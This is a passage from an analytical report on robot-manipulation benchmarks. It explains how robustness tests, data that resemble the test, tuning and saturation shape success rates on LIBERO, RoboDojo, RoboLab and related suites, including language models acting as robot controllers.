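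A model's average score over such changes depends heavily on how many hard ones the designers included. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) applies 22 changes to the opening scene or instruction in LIBERO-Goal, along with others while the robot is moving. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate successor to OpenVLA, scored 0% under seven of the 22 and over 80% under eleven.

### LIBERO-Plus: seven kinds of change

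*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, image noise, object layout, lighting, instruction wording and background. Ten policies that scored between 76.5% and 97.6% on standard LIBERO all scored lower under these changes. On average, their scores fell by 62 percentage points when the camera viewpoint changed and 60 when the starting pose changed, compared with 25 for wording and 23 for background.

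Fei and colleagues then built a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks, and a policy attempts each task once. In the table, the OpenVLA-OFT columns show scores for one model used for all four suites, before and after further training on varied data. The π0.5 scores were listed by Liang and colleagues in 2026 and are for a model trained only on standard LIBERO.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, varied data | π0.5 |
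|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% | 78.4% |
| Arm's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | 73.6% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | 84.5% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| Wording | 81.0% | 85.8% | 80.8% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| All 10,030 tasks | 67.9% | 79.5% | 84.4% |

Part of the difference between policies comes from their cameras. LIBERO-Plus moves only the outside camera, so a policy with a wrist camera keeps one familiar view. In the first analysis, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% with a moved camera, while a version without the wrist camera scored 16.8%. The wrist view also explains much of the resistance to lighting changes. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials, but they succeeded in almost none when both cameras were black.

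Fei and colleagues checked whether the small loss from new wording reflected good language understanding by removing the instruction altogether. OpenVLA-OFT's score hardly changed on LIBERO-Object, although it dropped clearly on LIBERO-Long. On LIBERO-Object, the policy can evidently work out what to fetch from the scene alone. When Fei and colleagues kept the scene but asked for a different object in it, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and the robot often went for the original object. This is stronger evidence than a score on reworded sentences, because a policy that ignores the instruction can pass a rewording test but not a test with a new target.

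Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues describe as modest are large. Their tests move the camera up to twice as far away, or rotate it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. A policy trained with only one camera position is unlikely to handle such changes, so failing these tests is not a sign of a hidden defect.

Task selection also lowers the scores. According to the supplement to *LIBERO-Plus*, the team generated 14,000 altered tasks, dropped those that all or most of its baseline policies could solve, and balanced the rest. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one checkpoint of the policy ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on the altered tasks, or 8,027 of 10,030. If it had also solved all 3,970 dropped tasks, it would have scored 85.7% on the full 14,000. The benchmark is good for comparing policies, but ABot-M0's 80% score does not measure the share of all such changes that it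 can handle.

Instruction errors affected this benchmark as well. Chen and colleagues found that some policies received instructions with camera settings or other file details added. When they cleaned up the instructions, π0.5's score on the camera changes in LIBERO-Object rose from 84.3% to 92.4%, so about half of its failures there had to do with the faulty instructions rather than the camera changes.

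### How much varied training data recovers

To see whether training could fix the weaknesses, Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 successful demonstrations in altered scenes and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. Its total success rate rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, recovering about two fifths of the drop from its 97.6% on standard LIBERO.

The gain was uneven because the demonstrations covered only some of the changes tested. They included moved cameras, and the score on that test rose by 37 points to nearly the level on standard LIBERO. Changed starting poses were not included, and the policy still failed in 70% of trials that used them. The team varied the object layout by adding distracting objects but did not move the target, because its automatic method could not reliably produce demonstrations for moved targets.

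Much of what the test exposes is therefore missing variety in the training data, which a developer can often supply. This gives LIBERO-Plus the same weakness as SimplerEnv. Once a developer trains on the kinds of change in the test, a high score no longer shows that the policy can handle unfamiliar conditions. For this reason, *Leap-VLA* marks the entry trained on LIBERO-Plus data as not comparable with the others.

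Other methods improve scores without such data, but their gains are also uneven. *StellaVLA* (2026) gives its policy a structured demonstration of the task as an extra input. The policy scored 85.1% on LIBERO-Plus and beat a similar policy by 23.5 points under camera changes, but by only 0.1 points when the layout changed. The demonstration describes where objects were in another scene, so it helps little once they have moved.

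### LIBERO-X: changes that add up

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus mostly change one thing at a time, while a robot in a new room faces many changes at once. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes and found that two at once hurt performance more than their separate effects would predict. In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark around combined changes, with five levels that each keep the changes from the level before.

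The team also collected 2,520 new training demonstrations from people wearing virtual-reality headsets, covering 600 tasks in 100 scenes. Each scene has about six tasks, so the scene alone does not show which task to do. The team trained five VLAs on this data and ran ten trials per test task.

| Level | What it adds | π0.5 | Average of five VLAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts of the objects | 65.2% | 39.4% |
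| 2 | Larger shifts | 53.2% | 29.6% |
| 3 | Objects swap places, and irrelevant ones appear | 36.0% | 17.0% |
| 4 | New colours, textures and sizes, unseen objects, lookalikes | 24.1% | 11.5% |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 18.0% | 8.2% |

The largest drop comes at level 3, where the average falls by 12.7 points, or 43% of the remaining score. This agrees with LIBERO-PRO, where swapping positions also greatly reduced scores. At level 4, objects absent from the training data were far harder than lookalikes. π0.5 succeeded in 7.2% of trials with unseen objects and 28.9% with lookalikes.

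Because the changes accumulate, the levels don't isolate the effect of each one. Rewording lowers the success rate by only 3.3 points at level 5, but by then the policies already fail nearly nine times in ten, so few successes remain to lose.

At level 1, LIBERO-X mainly measures how well a policy learns from a few varied demonstrations, so the low scores there also have little to do with robustness. The training data contain about four demonstrations per task, compared with 50 in LIBERO, and the time limit is only 1.1 times the average human time.

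Wang and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT after training it on the LIBERO-Plus demonstrations. It scored 0.9% at level 1, compared with 29.0% after training on their own smaller set. They conclude that varied movements matter more than the amount of data, since LIBERO-Plus reuses the movements in LIBERO's original demonstrations. That is plausible, but their own demonstrations also come from the scenes and tasks used to build the LIBERO-X test, which may explain part of the gap.

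### Grasping well but choosing the wrong object

A success rate reflects both how well a robot grasps and whether it chooses the right object. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) measured these separately in a simulated task. Five objects, including an apple, a mug and a marker, lay on a table, and the instruction named the one to grasp. For each trial, they recorded whether the robot held the named object at the end, whether it grasped any object at some point, and whether its hand ended within 5 cm of the named object.

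The researchers made the object positions less predictable in four steps. At first, each object stayed within its own 4 by 6 cm region, similar to LIBERO. In the last step, it could lie anywhere in a 35 by 50 cm area. They trained SmolVLA, a 450-million-parameter VLA, on new demonstrations at every step, so the test always matched the training data.

| Object positions | Holds the named object | Grasped any object | Ended near the named object |
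|---|---|---|---|
| Regions of 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Regions of 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Regions of 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere | 2% | 12% | 4% |

The hand nearly always ends up in the right place when each object has its own region, but almost never when the regions are removed. Training on 100,000 demonstrations instead of 10,000 did not help SmolVLA and raised π0.5 only from 4% to 6%.

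Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies can still grasp objects but no longer connect the word to the right one. The bottom row does not fully support this, because the robot grasped anything in only 12% of trials. Even with a single object on the table, and so no choice to make, SmolVLA succeeded in only 15%. When objects can lie anywhere, grasping is also a large part of the problem.

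A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers used small regions again, but each object appeared in three of the five regions during training and in the other two only during the test, so the test included new combinations of familiar objects and regions. On familiar combinations, SmolVLA held the named object in 44% of trials and ended near it in all trials. On new combinations, it never succeeded and ended near the object in 2% of trials, although it grasped something in 31%.

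A robot that picked one of the five regions at random would end near the right object about 20% of the time. SmolVLA's 2% is far lower, so it was not ignoring the instruction. It seems to have learned to go where the named object had been in training. A test that only removes the instruction would not have shown this.

Emukpere and colleagues studied one skill in one simulated scene, with 100 trials per result. They tuned each policy's settings and reported the best result, which makes the low scores more striking. Their test of π0.5 is weaker evidence because they trained only the part that produces actions and kept its image encoder fixed, and better training might have raised its scores.

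### What a drop can tell a reader

Jiang and colleagues object that LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus test policies outside their training data. A policy may fail there because it generalises weakly, even if it has not memorised anything in particular. Their own test on CALVIN avoids most of this problem because it redraws positions within the range that the training data cover. The retrained policies in the picking study also avoid most of it.

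The objection matters for the diagnosis and the remedy. If a policy fails because it has never seen another camera angle, more varied data may fix it, as it did for OpenVLA-OFT. If the policy has linked a word to a place, it needs demonstrations with objects in new combinations, and more of the same will not help. In either case, it is wrong to read a LIBERO score of 97%, as people usually do, to mean that the robot can fetch the ketchup wherever it is placed.

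A policy can keep its score when its instructions are reworded either because it understands them or because it ignores them. Only a test in which the correct action changes with the instructions can distinguish these explanations.

### Running the checks on the ten-task design

In the laboratory's own design, a robot moves one of five objects to a plate or a basket. For this design, each check below would take at most about two hours of simulated arm movement per 500 trials, plus any training.

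| Claim about the policy | Check | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Its score required a large pretrained model | Train a small network on the same 500 demonstrations, with a task number in place of the words | The small network scores within a few points |
| It was not tuned to the public layouts | Run it on the 50 fresh layouts | A clear drop, although both sets come from the same generator |
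| It understands the destination | Leave "mug to basket" and "bowl to plate" out of training, then test them | Success near zero on these two, with the other eight unchanged |
| It copes with a moved camera | Move the camera in small steps, and print the instruction that the policy receives | Success falls sharply at the first step |

The test instructions use wordings that don't appear in training, so the small network needs a table that maps each wording to its task number. Jiang and colleagues did the same on CALVIN, where several wordings share one number.

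The laboratory can also log which object the robot grasps. Suppose the policy succeeds in 400 of 500 trials, grasps something in 470 and grasps the named object in 430. Then 30 of the 100 failures are failures to grasp, 40 are wrong choices and 30 happen while the robot is carrying or setting down the right object. If the robot grasps the mug in the "mug to basket" test but still carries it to the plate, the policy has learned to take mugs to the plate regardless of the instruction. The public test, on which it scored 80%, could not have detected this.

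## Why simulated pick-and-place scores change so fast between model generations

In 2024, the VLA OpenVLA succeeded in 76.5% of trials on LIBERO's four usual suites. By 2026, the best policies succeeded in about 99%. Part of the rise comes from better robot control, and the rest comes from training data that resemble the test, from tuning, and from how easy the test is. Not all of these causes would help a robot with a new task, so they need to be separated before the scores can be used to judge how fast robots are improving.

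### Scores from 2023 to 2026

For every row in the LIBERO table, developers trained the policy on demonstrations of the same tasks they tested it on.

| Year | Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Mean | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Best network in the original LIBERO paper | 83% | 78% | 82% | 48% | 73% | History |
| 2024 | OpenVLA | 84.7% | 88.4% | 79.2% | 53.7% | 76.5% | History |
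| 2024 | π0 | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% | 94.2% | History |
| 2025 | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% | 97.1% | History |
| 2025 | π0.5 | – | – | – | – | 96.9% | Common baseline |
| 2026 | E0.5 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 98.9% | Current level |

The protocols are close but not identical. OpenVLA uses only the outside camera, for example, while π0 and OpenVLA-OFT also use a wrist camera.

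OpenVLA has seven billion parameters and was pretrained on 970,000 real robot demonstrations. But its mean LIBERO score was only about four points higher than that of the small 2023 networks, and it scored lower than they did on Goal. The large jump came with π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, so size and pretraining alone do not explain it.

The table omits Google's RT-1 (2022) and RT-2 (2023) and the open policy Octo (2024) because they have no standard LIBERO scores. Their simulated results come from SimplerEnv, whose original experiments included RT-1-X and RT-2-X, versions of RT-1 and RT-2 trained on data from many laboratories. RT-2-X ran only on the Google robot, where it averaged about 60% over three tasks. CogACT later averaged 83% on the same tasks.

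| Test | Year | Policy | Success rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 2023 | RT-1-X | 1% | History |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 2024 | Octo | 16% | History |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 2024 | OpenVLA | 2% | History |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 2024 | CogACT | 52% | History |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 2025 | X-VLA | 95.8% | Near the ceiling |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 2026 | Best published by mid-year | 97.9% | Current level |
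| RLBench, 18 tasks | 2024 | RVT-2 | 81.4% | History |
| RLBench, 18 tasks | 2025 | BridgeVLA | 88.2% | History |
| RLBench, 18 tasks | August 2026 | BridgeVLA++ | 93.7% | Current level |

RLBench scores have risen more steadily than the others. Stanford's AI Index 2026 gives 89.4% as the best score, which lies between the two BridgeVLA results and so probably refers to the same 18 tasks. Both BridgeVLA policies, developed by Li and colleagues, turn depth-camera data into flat views of the scene and mark the next hand position on them. This work has its own methods and baselines, so the changes that raised LIBERO scores did not automatically affect it.

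### Changes in how policies produce actions

OpenVLA predicts one action at a time, each from a single image. It writes each action as seven tokens, the units in which a language model produces text, and each token selects one of 256 values. OpenVLA-OFT keeps the pretrained model and changes how it produces actions, adding the changes step by step.

| Version | LIBERO-Long | Mean of four suites | Mean failure rate |
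|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 53.7% | 76.5% | 23.5% |
| Predicts eight actions in one pass | 86.5% | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| Also outputs continuous numbers instead of tokens | 90.7% | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Also receives the wrist camera and the arm's state | 94.5% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

Predicting several actions at once, called action chunking, reduces the number of decisions in a trial. A trial of 400 control steps takes 400 decisions with OpenVLA and 50 with chunks of eight. If each decision has a 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake, the policy avoids such mistakes in 67% of trials with 400 decisions and 95% of trials with 50. Consistent with this, chunking added 33 points on LIBERO-Long and only four on LIBERO-Object, where trials are shorter. It also made the policy about 26 times faster, because the model no longer generates tokens one at a time.

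Chunks can also be too long. π0.5 did much worse on LIBERO-Object when it executed 50 actions per view instead of 10, because it could not correct its movement between views.

Continuous outputs avoid the rounding to 256 values. Training on them also penalises large errors more than small ones, whereas training with tokens treats a value one step from the right answer as no better than one at the far end of the range. A diffusion model, a more elaborate way of generating continuous actions, scored 95.4%, practically the same as direct prediction.

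The last step adds two inputs at once, so we can't tell how much the wrist camera contributed on its own. The wrist camera gives a close view of the gripper and the object, which the arm often hides from the outside camera.

The benefit of continuous outputs depends on the benchmark. On LIBERO-Long, π0, which outputs continuous actions, scored 85.2%, while its token-based version, π0-FAST, scored 60.2%. The order is reversed on RoboLab, a simulated benchmark of 120 tabletop tasks, where NVIDIA's leaderboard lists π0-FAST at 15.5% and π0 at 5.0%. A higher score on one benchmark therefore doesn't show that a design is better at controlling robots in general.

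Developers have also improved their fine-tuning recipes, the settings they use to train a pretrained model further on a benchmark's demonstrations. Two published versions of π0.5 started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same kind of RoboTwin data, but their scores in clean scenes differ by about 40 points. Liang and colleagues found a smaller but consistent gain from hiding the instruction in some training examples. When the robot runs, their policy computes one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference, which makes it rely more on the instruction.

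### More training data, and more kinds of it

The best evidence that data matter comes from experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the method fixed. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes a VLA pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot recordings, and reports that performance kept improving with more pretraining data and larger models. After post-training, the stronger pretrained models also did better on real robots in unfamiliar surroundings, without further adjustment. On RoboCasa365, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 reached 57.6%, compared with a previous best of 46.6%. The Toyota study described earlier also found a smooth improvement with more data, at a smaller scale.

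Comparisons between different models are weaker evidence because the models differ in more than data. CogACT2 has 2.4 billion parameters, about a third as many as OpenVLA, but was trained on 2.5 million robot demonstrations. Liang and colleagues also made training examples from still photographs by computing where a robot's hand would have to move to reach an object in the picture, and they report that this improved the policy after fine-tuning. CogACT2 scored 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus, about ten points above the score they list for π0.5.

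### Demonstrations from the test's own simulator

OpenVLA scored 76.5% on LIBERO after further training on demonstrations from the same simulator. It scored 2% on SimplerEnv's WidowX tasks, where it relied on recordings of real robots. The tasks also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, but policies clearly score much lower when the images and physics of the test are new to them.

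A policy trained on demonstrations from the test simulator has already seen the exact table, lighting, camera angle and object models it will face, along with movements that work under the simulator's physics. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* argues that a strong score after such training shows only that the model memorised the set-up. This claim goes too far, because the policy still has to handle new object positions, but the paper is right that the score does not measure performance in an unfamiliar scene.

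Simulated data have also become part of pretraining. Purely simulated sources supply 6,964 of the 9,844 hours (71%) of robot data that Liang and colleagues used for CogACT2. RoboCasa365, which shares its simulation toolkit, robosuite, with LIBERO, has the most demonstrations of any source after the real AgiBot recordings. Liang and colleagues say that none of the data target a particular benchmark. Even so, a model pretrained this way has already been trained on images of simulated kitchens and a simulated Franka arm, an advantage that OpenVLA did not have. How much this adds to its scores is unclear without a version trained on the real data alone.

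SimplerEnv shows the extreme case. The small networks that scored 94.8% there learned from scripted demonstrations recorded next to the official test positions.

### Many teams tuning to the same public tests

In March 2026, 79 papers reported LIBERO results, more than two a day. Jiang and colleagues point out that authors choose which benchmarks to report and tune their methods until they get the best score on them. As a result, new papers almost always claim a record on every benchmark they include.

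When many teams test on the same suite, the record rises even without any tuning. Suppose 79 teams each test a policy with a true success rate of 97% on one suite of 500 trials. Their average score will be close to 97%, but the best of the 79 scores will average about 98.7%. Readers who watch only the record will see a gain of 1.7 points, although no policy is better than any other.

Tuning also makes scores change faster, because researchers can choose the learning rate, training time, number of actions per view and checkpoint by looking at test scores. Redrawing LIBERO's starting states barely changed the scores of three VLAs, so those policies are not fitted to the individual states. They may still be fitted to the suite as a whole, for example if developers adjusted the training time until the policy did well on its ten tasks.

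Some systems now revise their own skills. 雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆*, a trade-press article, describes one called WorldScape R²SI. Its program reviews recordings of failed attempts and rewrites the robot's written skills. In one RoboDojo task, the robot had to line up three blocks with a ruler within 200 control steps. The robot needed 215 on average and scored zero. After the program revised the skill, the robot succeeded on all eight of the same layouts, averaging 140 steps.

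That result alone does not show whether the skill improved in general or was only fitted to eight layouts. In another task, pushing a T-shaped block, the developers froze the revised skill and tested it on three new layouts. It succeeded on all three, which is encouraging, but three layouts are a very small sample.

Chen and colleagues, who built RoboDojo, tried to limit tuning to the benchmark. Their main leaderboard uses public layouts so that anyone can reproduce a result, but every official submission also has to pass a check on hidden layouts. Developers must release the checkpoint, code and videos before a score counts as verified. The hidden layouts catch policies that work only on the public ones, but a team can still adjust its training to the 42 tasks.

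### Why failures say more near 100%

The mean LIBERO success rate rose two points between π0.5 and E0.5, from 96.9% to 98.9%. The failure rate fell from 3.1% to 1.1%, so the newer policy fails about a third as often. When success rates are near 100%, the change in failure rate describes progress better than the gain in points.

Very low failure rates are hard to measure, though. The best published score on LIBERO-Long, 98.8%, corresponds to six failures in 500 trials, and the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%. As failure rates fall, errors in the test also account for a larger share of the remaining failures. On RoboTwin, repairing the success checkers changed 3.1% of the verdicts on LingBot-VA's trials, while the best policy's failure rate in clean scenes was 4.2%.

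A new policy can no longer set a statistically significant record on three of the four suites. By mid-2026, the best published scores were 99.8% on Spatial, 100.0% on Object and 99.5% on Goal, which leave at most three failures in 500 trials. To show a significant improvement, an exact paired test needs at least five trials that only the new policy passes. On Long, the fourth suite, a new policy would have to fix at least five of the six remaining failures and cause no new ones.

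Once success rates approach 100%, the benchmark is saturated, and scores stop changing even if policies keep improving. A score that stays at 99% is therefore not evidence that progress has stalled. Nor did the earlier rise in scores show that robots had become generally capable.

### How much of a gain needs language or robot pretraining

On LIBERO-Long, the success rate rose from OpenVLA's 53.7% to a best of 98.8%, a gain of 45.1 points. Jiang and colleagues' small network, which has no language model or robot pretraining, scored 92.4%, or 38.7 points more than OpenVLA. This means 86% of the gain was available without a language model or robot pretraining. The share falls to 76% if the network's last checkpoint is used instead of its best one.

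The network shows only that a policy could get most of the gain this way, but OpenVLA-OFT's results suggest that the VLAs did too. OpenVLA-OFT added 40.8 points on LIBERO-Long to the same pretrained model by changing its actions, inputs and training. Most of the rise on this suite therefore did not require more knowledge of language or training on more robots.

The last 6.4 points removed most of the failures that were left. The failure rate fell from 46.3% with OpenVLA to 7.6% with the small network, then to 1.2% with the best policy, about a sixfold reduction at each step. It is unclear whether the last step needed pretraining, since nobody has shown how far a small network can go with more tuning.

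RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa give a different result:

| Test | Widely cited VLA | Small network | Best published by mid-2026 | Gain from VLA to best | Part of the gain the small network reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | OpenVLA, 53.7% | 92.4% | 98.8% | 45.1 points | 38.7 points |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean scenes | X-VLA, 72.8% | 60.4% | 95.8% | 23.0 points | None |
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | GR00T N1, 49.6% | 18.8% | 79.2% | 29.6 points | None |

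On these two benchmarks, the small network scores below the older VLA, so its results are no reason to discount the later gains. The starting points differ, because OpenVLA is a year older than X-VLA and GR00T N1. Another kind of small network might also do better. Still, a 20-point rise on RoboCasa is much better evidence of new ability than a 20-point rise on LIBERO-Long.

### Newer tests start low

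On LIBERO, several generations of policies now score within a few points of one another. The same policies are far apart on newer tests:

| Policy | Year | LIBERO mean | RoboLab | RoboDojo, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2024 | 94.2% | 5.0% | 1.53% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2025 | 97.1% | – | 0.02% |
| π0.5 | 2025 | 96.9% | 28.0% | 6.91% |
| DM0.5 | 2026 | 99.0% | – | 19.34% |

π0.5 scores less than three points higher than π0 on LIBERO, but 23 points higher on RoboLab. OpenVLA-OFT scores slightly higher than π0.5 on LIBERO, but only 0.02% on RoboDojo, which corresponds to one success in 6,300 trials. Part of the reason for the low RoboDojo score is probably that the benchmark uses a two-armed robot, while OpenVLA was trained mostly on data from single-armed ones.

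NVIDIA designed RoboLab so that people can add tasks within minutes and retire those that have become too easy. The tasks are tabletop pick-and-place, but they also require counting, comparing sizes or understanding phrases such as "the orange or the lime". The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes an earlier stage, when Cosmos3-Nano-Policy had just entered the list above the previous top two, π0.5 and DreamZero. On NVIDIA's current list, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy has 36.8% and the leader, AMP1, has 86.0%. RoboLab is therefore already approaching the range where scores no longer separate the best systems, though the runner-up is well behind at 57.1%.

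On RoboCasa365, the best policy in the benchmark's own paper averaged 20.0% success, and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 later reached 57.6%. The newer policy had far more pretraining data, so the increase reflects progress in both methods and data collection. The best initial score in the hardest category, tasks absent from the training data, was 4.4%, which leaves room for improvement.

**RoboDojo.** Its simulated test has changed fastest:

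| Date in 2026 | Leading policy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 8.80% |
| 24 August | DM0.5 | 19.34% |
| 9 October | VPP2 | 32.26% |
| For comparison | Expert human operators steering the simulated robot | 76.03% |

The first leader and the human result come from Chen and colleagues. DM0.5's score comes from its developer's model card, *DM05 MEM Robodojo Sim*. The source for VPP2 is a news item by 高 (2026), *星动纪元VPP2获RoboDojo榜首*, which reports that the developers used only the standard training set.

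The success rate nearly quadrupled in 14 weeks, but DM0.5's part of the rise came mostly from one category, memory. RoboDojo averages five categories equally, although memory has only six of the 42 tasks. In one memory task, the robot covers three coloured blocks with cups and then uncovers them in a given order. Most policies act only on the current images, which don't show which block is under each cup. DM0.5 also receives up to 20 earlier images, one per second. It scored 47.44% on memory, compared with 12.11% for the July leader. This difference accounts for about two thirds of DM0.5's 10.5-point overall lead.

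Scores also depend on who trains the policy. DM0 scored 0.05% in July, when the RoboDojo team trained and tested 30 policies itself. The developer of its successor, DM0.5, trained its own entry, which scored 19.34%. 齐 (2026), in *没有全科优秀，具身模型别想进入百万小时*, an enthusiastic trade-press report, credits both better pretraining and fine-tuning designed for the test for the improvement. The higher score therefore reflects both a new model and the developer's own fine-tuning.

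In July, 17 of the 30 policies averaged below 2% on RoboDojo, so success rates hardly distinguish them. RoboDojo is also designed to stay hard. In its generalisation tasks, policies train on demonstrations from standard scenes, but half of the trials use random backgrounds, lighting and clutter. The July leader's partial-credit score in these tasks was 21.98 in standard scenes and 1.57 in random ones. If RoboDojo later released demonstrations of the same tasks in random scenes, as RoboTwin does, scores would probably climb quickly.

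### General language models as robot controllers

Since autumn 2026, general language models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have also been competing on these benchmarks. They control a robot by writing programs or calling movement tools, then look at the result and adjust. They don't need demonstrations of each task. The top two entries on RoboLab, AMP1 and SenseNova-RoboRSI, both use language models this way.

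| Test | Robot | Best language models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Robotics-Sim, November 2026 | Simulated humanoid | GPT-6.2 Astra 71.0, Claude Fable 5.2 57.5, GPT-6.2 Sol 53.7 (points out of 100) | Loading dishes and laundry |
| RoboColiseum, October 2026 | Simulated robots, 78 tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 76.28, GPT-6 Astra 75.99 (points out of 100) | General manipulation |
| Robots' Last Exam, November 2026 | Simulated grippers or a simulated two-armed robot | Claude Fable 5.2: 5 of 16 workflows with grippers alone | No workflow completed with a full robot |
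| RoboDojo, agent track, October 2026 | Two-armed robot in simulated tasks | GPT-6 Astra 28.97 (partial-credit score) | Precise and long tasks |

All four tests are simulated. In AA-Robotics-Sim, a model gets five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, may keep its notes and code, and is then tested on ten new scenes per task. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 trials, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead is larger than chance would usually produce, but the gap between the other two is not. The 71.0 score includes partial credit, so it is not a success rate.

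The results differ greatly by task. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano and using an abacus. Across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 trials, and none of the models got any laundry into the washing machine. The company's earlier test, from October, used physical robot arms, so results from the two tests should not appear on the same chart.

RoboColiseum shows a similar pattern. 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026), a trade-press account of the organisers' report, says two specialised robot policies scored 77.54 and 76.92 overall, slightly ahead of the language models. The gap is wider in general manipulation, where the four language models scored 39 to 47 points and the specialised policies 63 to 66. But three of the language models beat every listed specialised policy at following instructions and understanding space.

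Poor image quality was the language models' main weakness. With dropped frames, a partly covered lens and added noise, GPT-6.1 Sol's score for following instructions fell from 95.5 to about 18, while Claude Opus 5.5 still scored about 76. The organisers also removed parts of the control software around GPT-6 Astra. Without a record of its earlier actions, it completed two of four block-inserting layouts instead of all four and often repeated the same movement. Four layouts are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that these scores depend on the control software as well as the model.

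Robots' Last Exam tests whole jobs, such as making a latte. Nine models each attempted 16 workflows once in each of two modes. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that when the models controlled free-floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. When they controlled a simulated robot with real joint limits, no model completed any. With so few attempts, five out of 16 is compatible with a true success rate between 14% and 56%, and zero out of 16 with a rate of up to 19%.

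Opus 5.5 also completed 39 of 80 single steps that started from a correct intermediate state. In a full workflow, each step starts from the state the previous one left, so a cup slightly out of place can ruin the drink later. CALVIN's chains of five tasks work the same way.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several benchmarks, including one with real robots, into an index. On the five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, the best policy now succeeds at least 80% of the time on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. By Playground's ratings, the leader's odds of outscoring π0 doubled every five months until September and have doubled every five weeks since.

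This faster pace depends heavily on two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which raised the top rating by 281 points within eight days. That multiplies the odds by about five. Dedicated robot policies still follow the slower trend. Playground also finds that GPT-6.2 Astra does much better with robots than its coding scores would predict, and suspects that its developer trained it specifically for robot use, though public results cannot confirm this. If it is true, a benchmark could jump again when another laboratory does the same, so extrapolating from a few weeks of data would be risky.

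Success rates also leave out time and money. A simulator can pause while a language model thinks. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about five hours per full workflow in Robots' Last Exam. On the hardest tasks in one real-robot test, Playground reports that the leading language model completed about one task in ten, at roughly 30 minutes and $115 per completed task.

### Wording a score so that it stays accurate

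A score applies to a particular policy, test and date. Claims that robots can or cannot do something leave out these details and are often wrong within months. In early July 2026, the best policy completed 9% of RoboDojo's simulated trials, but that figure was out of date by the end of August.

| Wording that misleads | Wording that stays accurate |
|---|---|
| Robots can pick and place objects 99% of the time. | In 2026, the policy E0.5 succeeded in 98.9% of 2,000 simulated trials on LIBERO, whose 40 tasks are the same ones that policies train on. |
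| Robots master 89.4% of manipulation tasks. | The AI Index 2026 gives 89.4% as the best success rate on RLBench, a simulated benchmark. |
| AI manages only 9% of household robot tasks. | On 3 July 2026, the best of 30 policies succeeded in 8.80% of trials in RoboDojo's simulated test. Expert human operators succeeded in 76.03%. |
| Language models cannot work as baristas. | In November 2026, none of nine language models completed any of 16 simulated workplace jobs with a full robot body, in one attempt each. |

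A reference point helps a later reader more than an adjective such as "impressive" or "poor". Useful reference points are the human result, the score of an older policy under the same protocol, and the score of a small network without language input. For LIBERO-Long, "98.8%, compared with 92.4% for a small network without language input" will still be informative when the record is 99.5%.

Measuring the speed of progress requires two scores from the same test. Comparing OpenVLA's 76.5% on LIBERO with a 2026 policy's 19% on RoboDojo would wrongly suggest that robots had become worse. When a new benchmark replaces a saturated one, researchers can keep scores comparable by running older policies on the new test, as RoboDojo did with π0 and OpenVLA-OFT. If only the old test is available, the failure rate and the number of trials show how much room for improvement remains.

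## Checking simulated scores against real robots

A simulated score can predict a real one in two ways. The success rates can match, so a policy that succeeds in 70% of simulated trials also succeeds in about 70% of real ones. Or only the ranking can match, so the policy with the higher simulated score is also the better one on a real robot. The ranking is enough for a developer choosing between two checkpoints, but a company deciding whether a robot is reliable enough to use needs the success rate.

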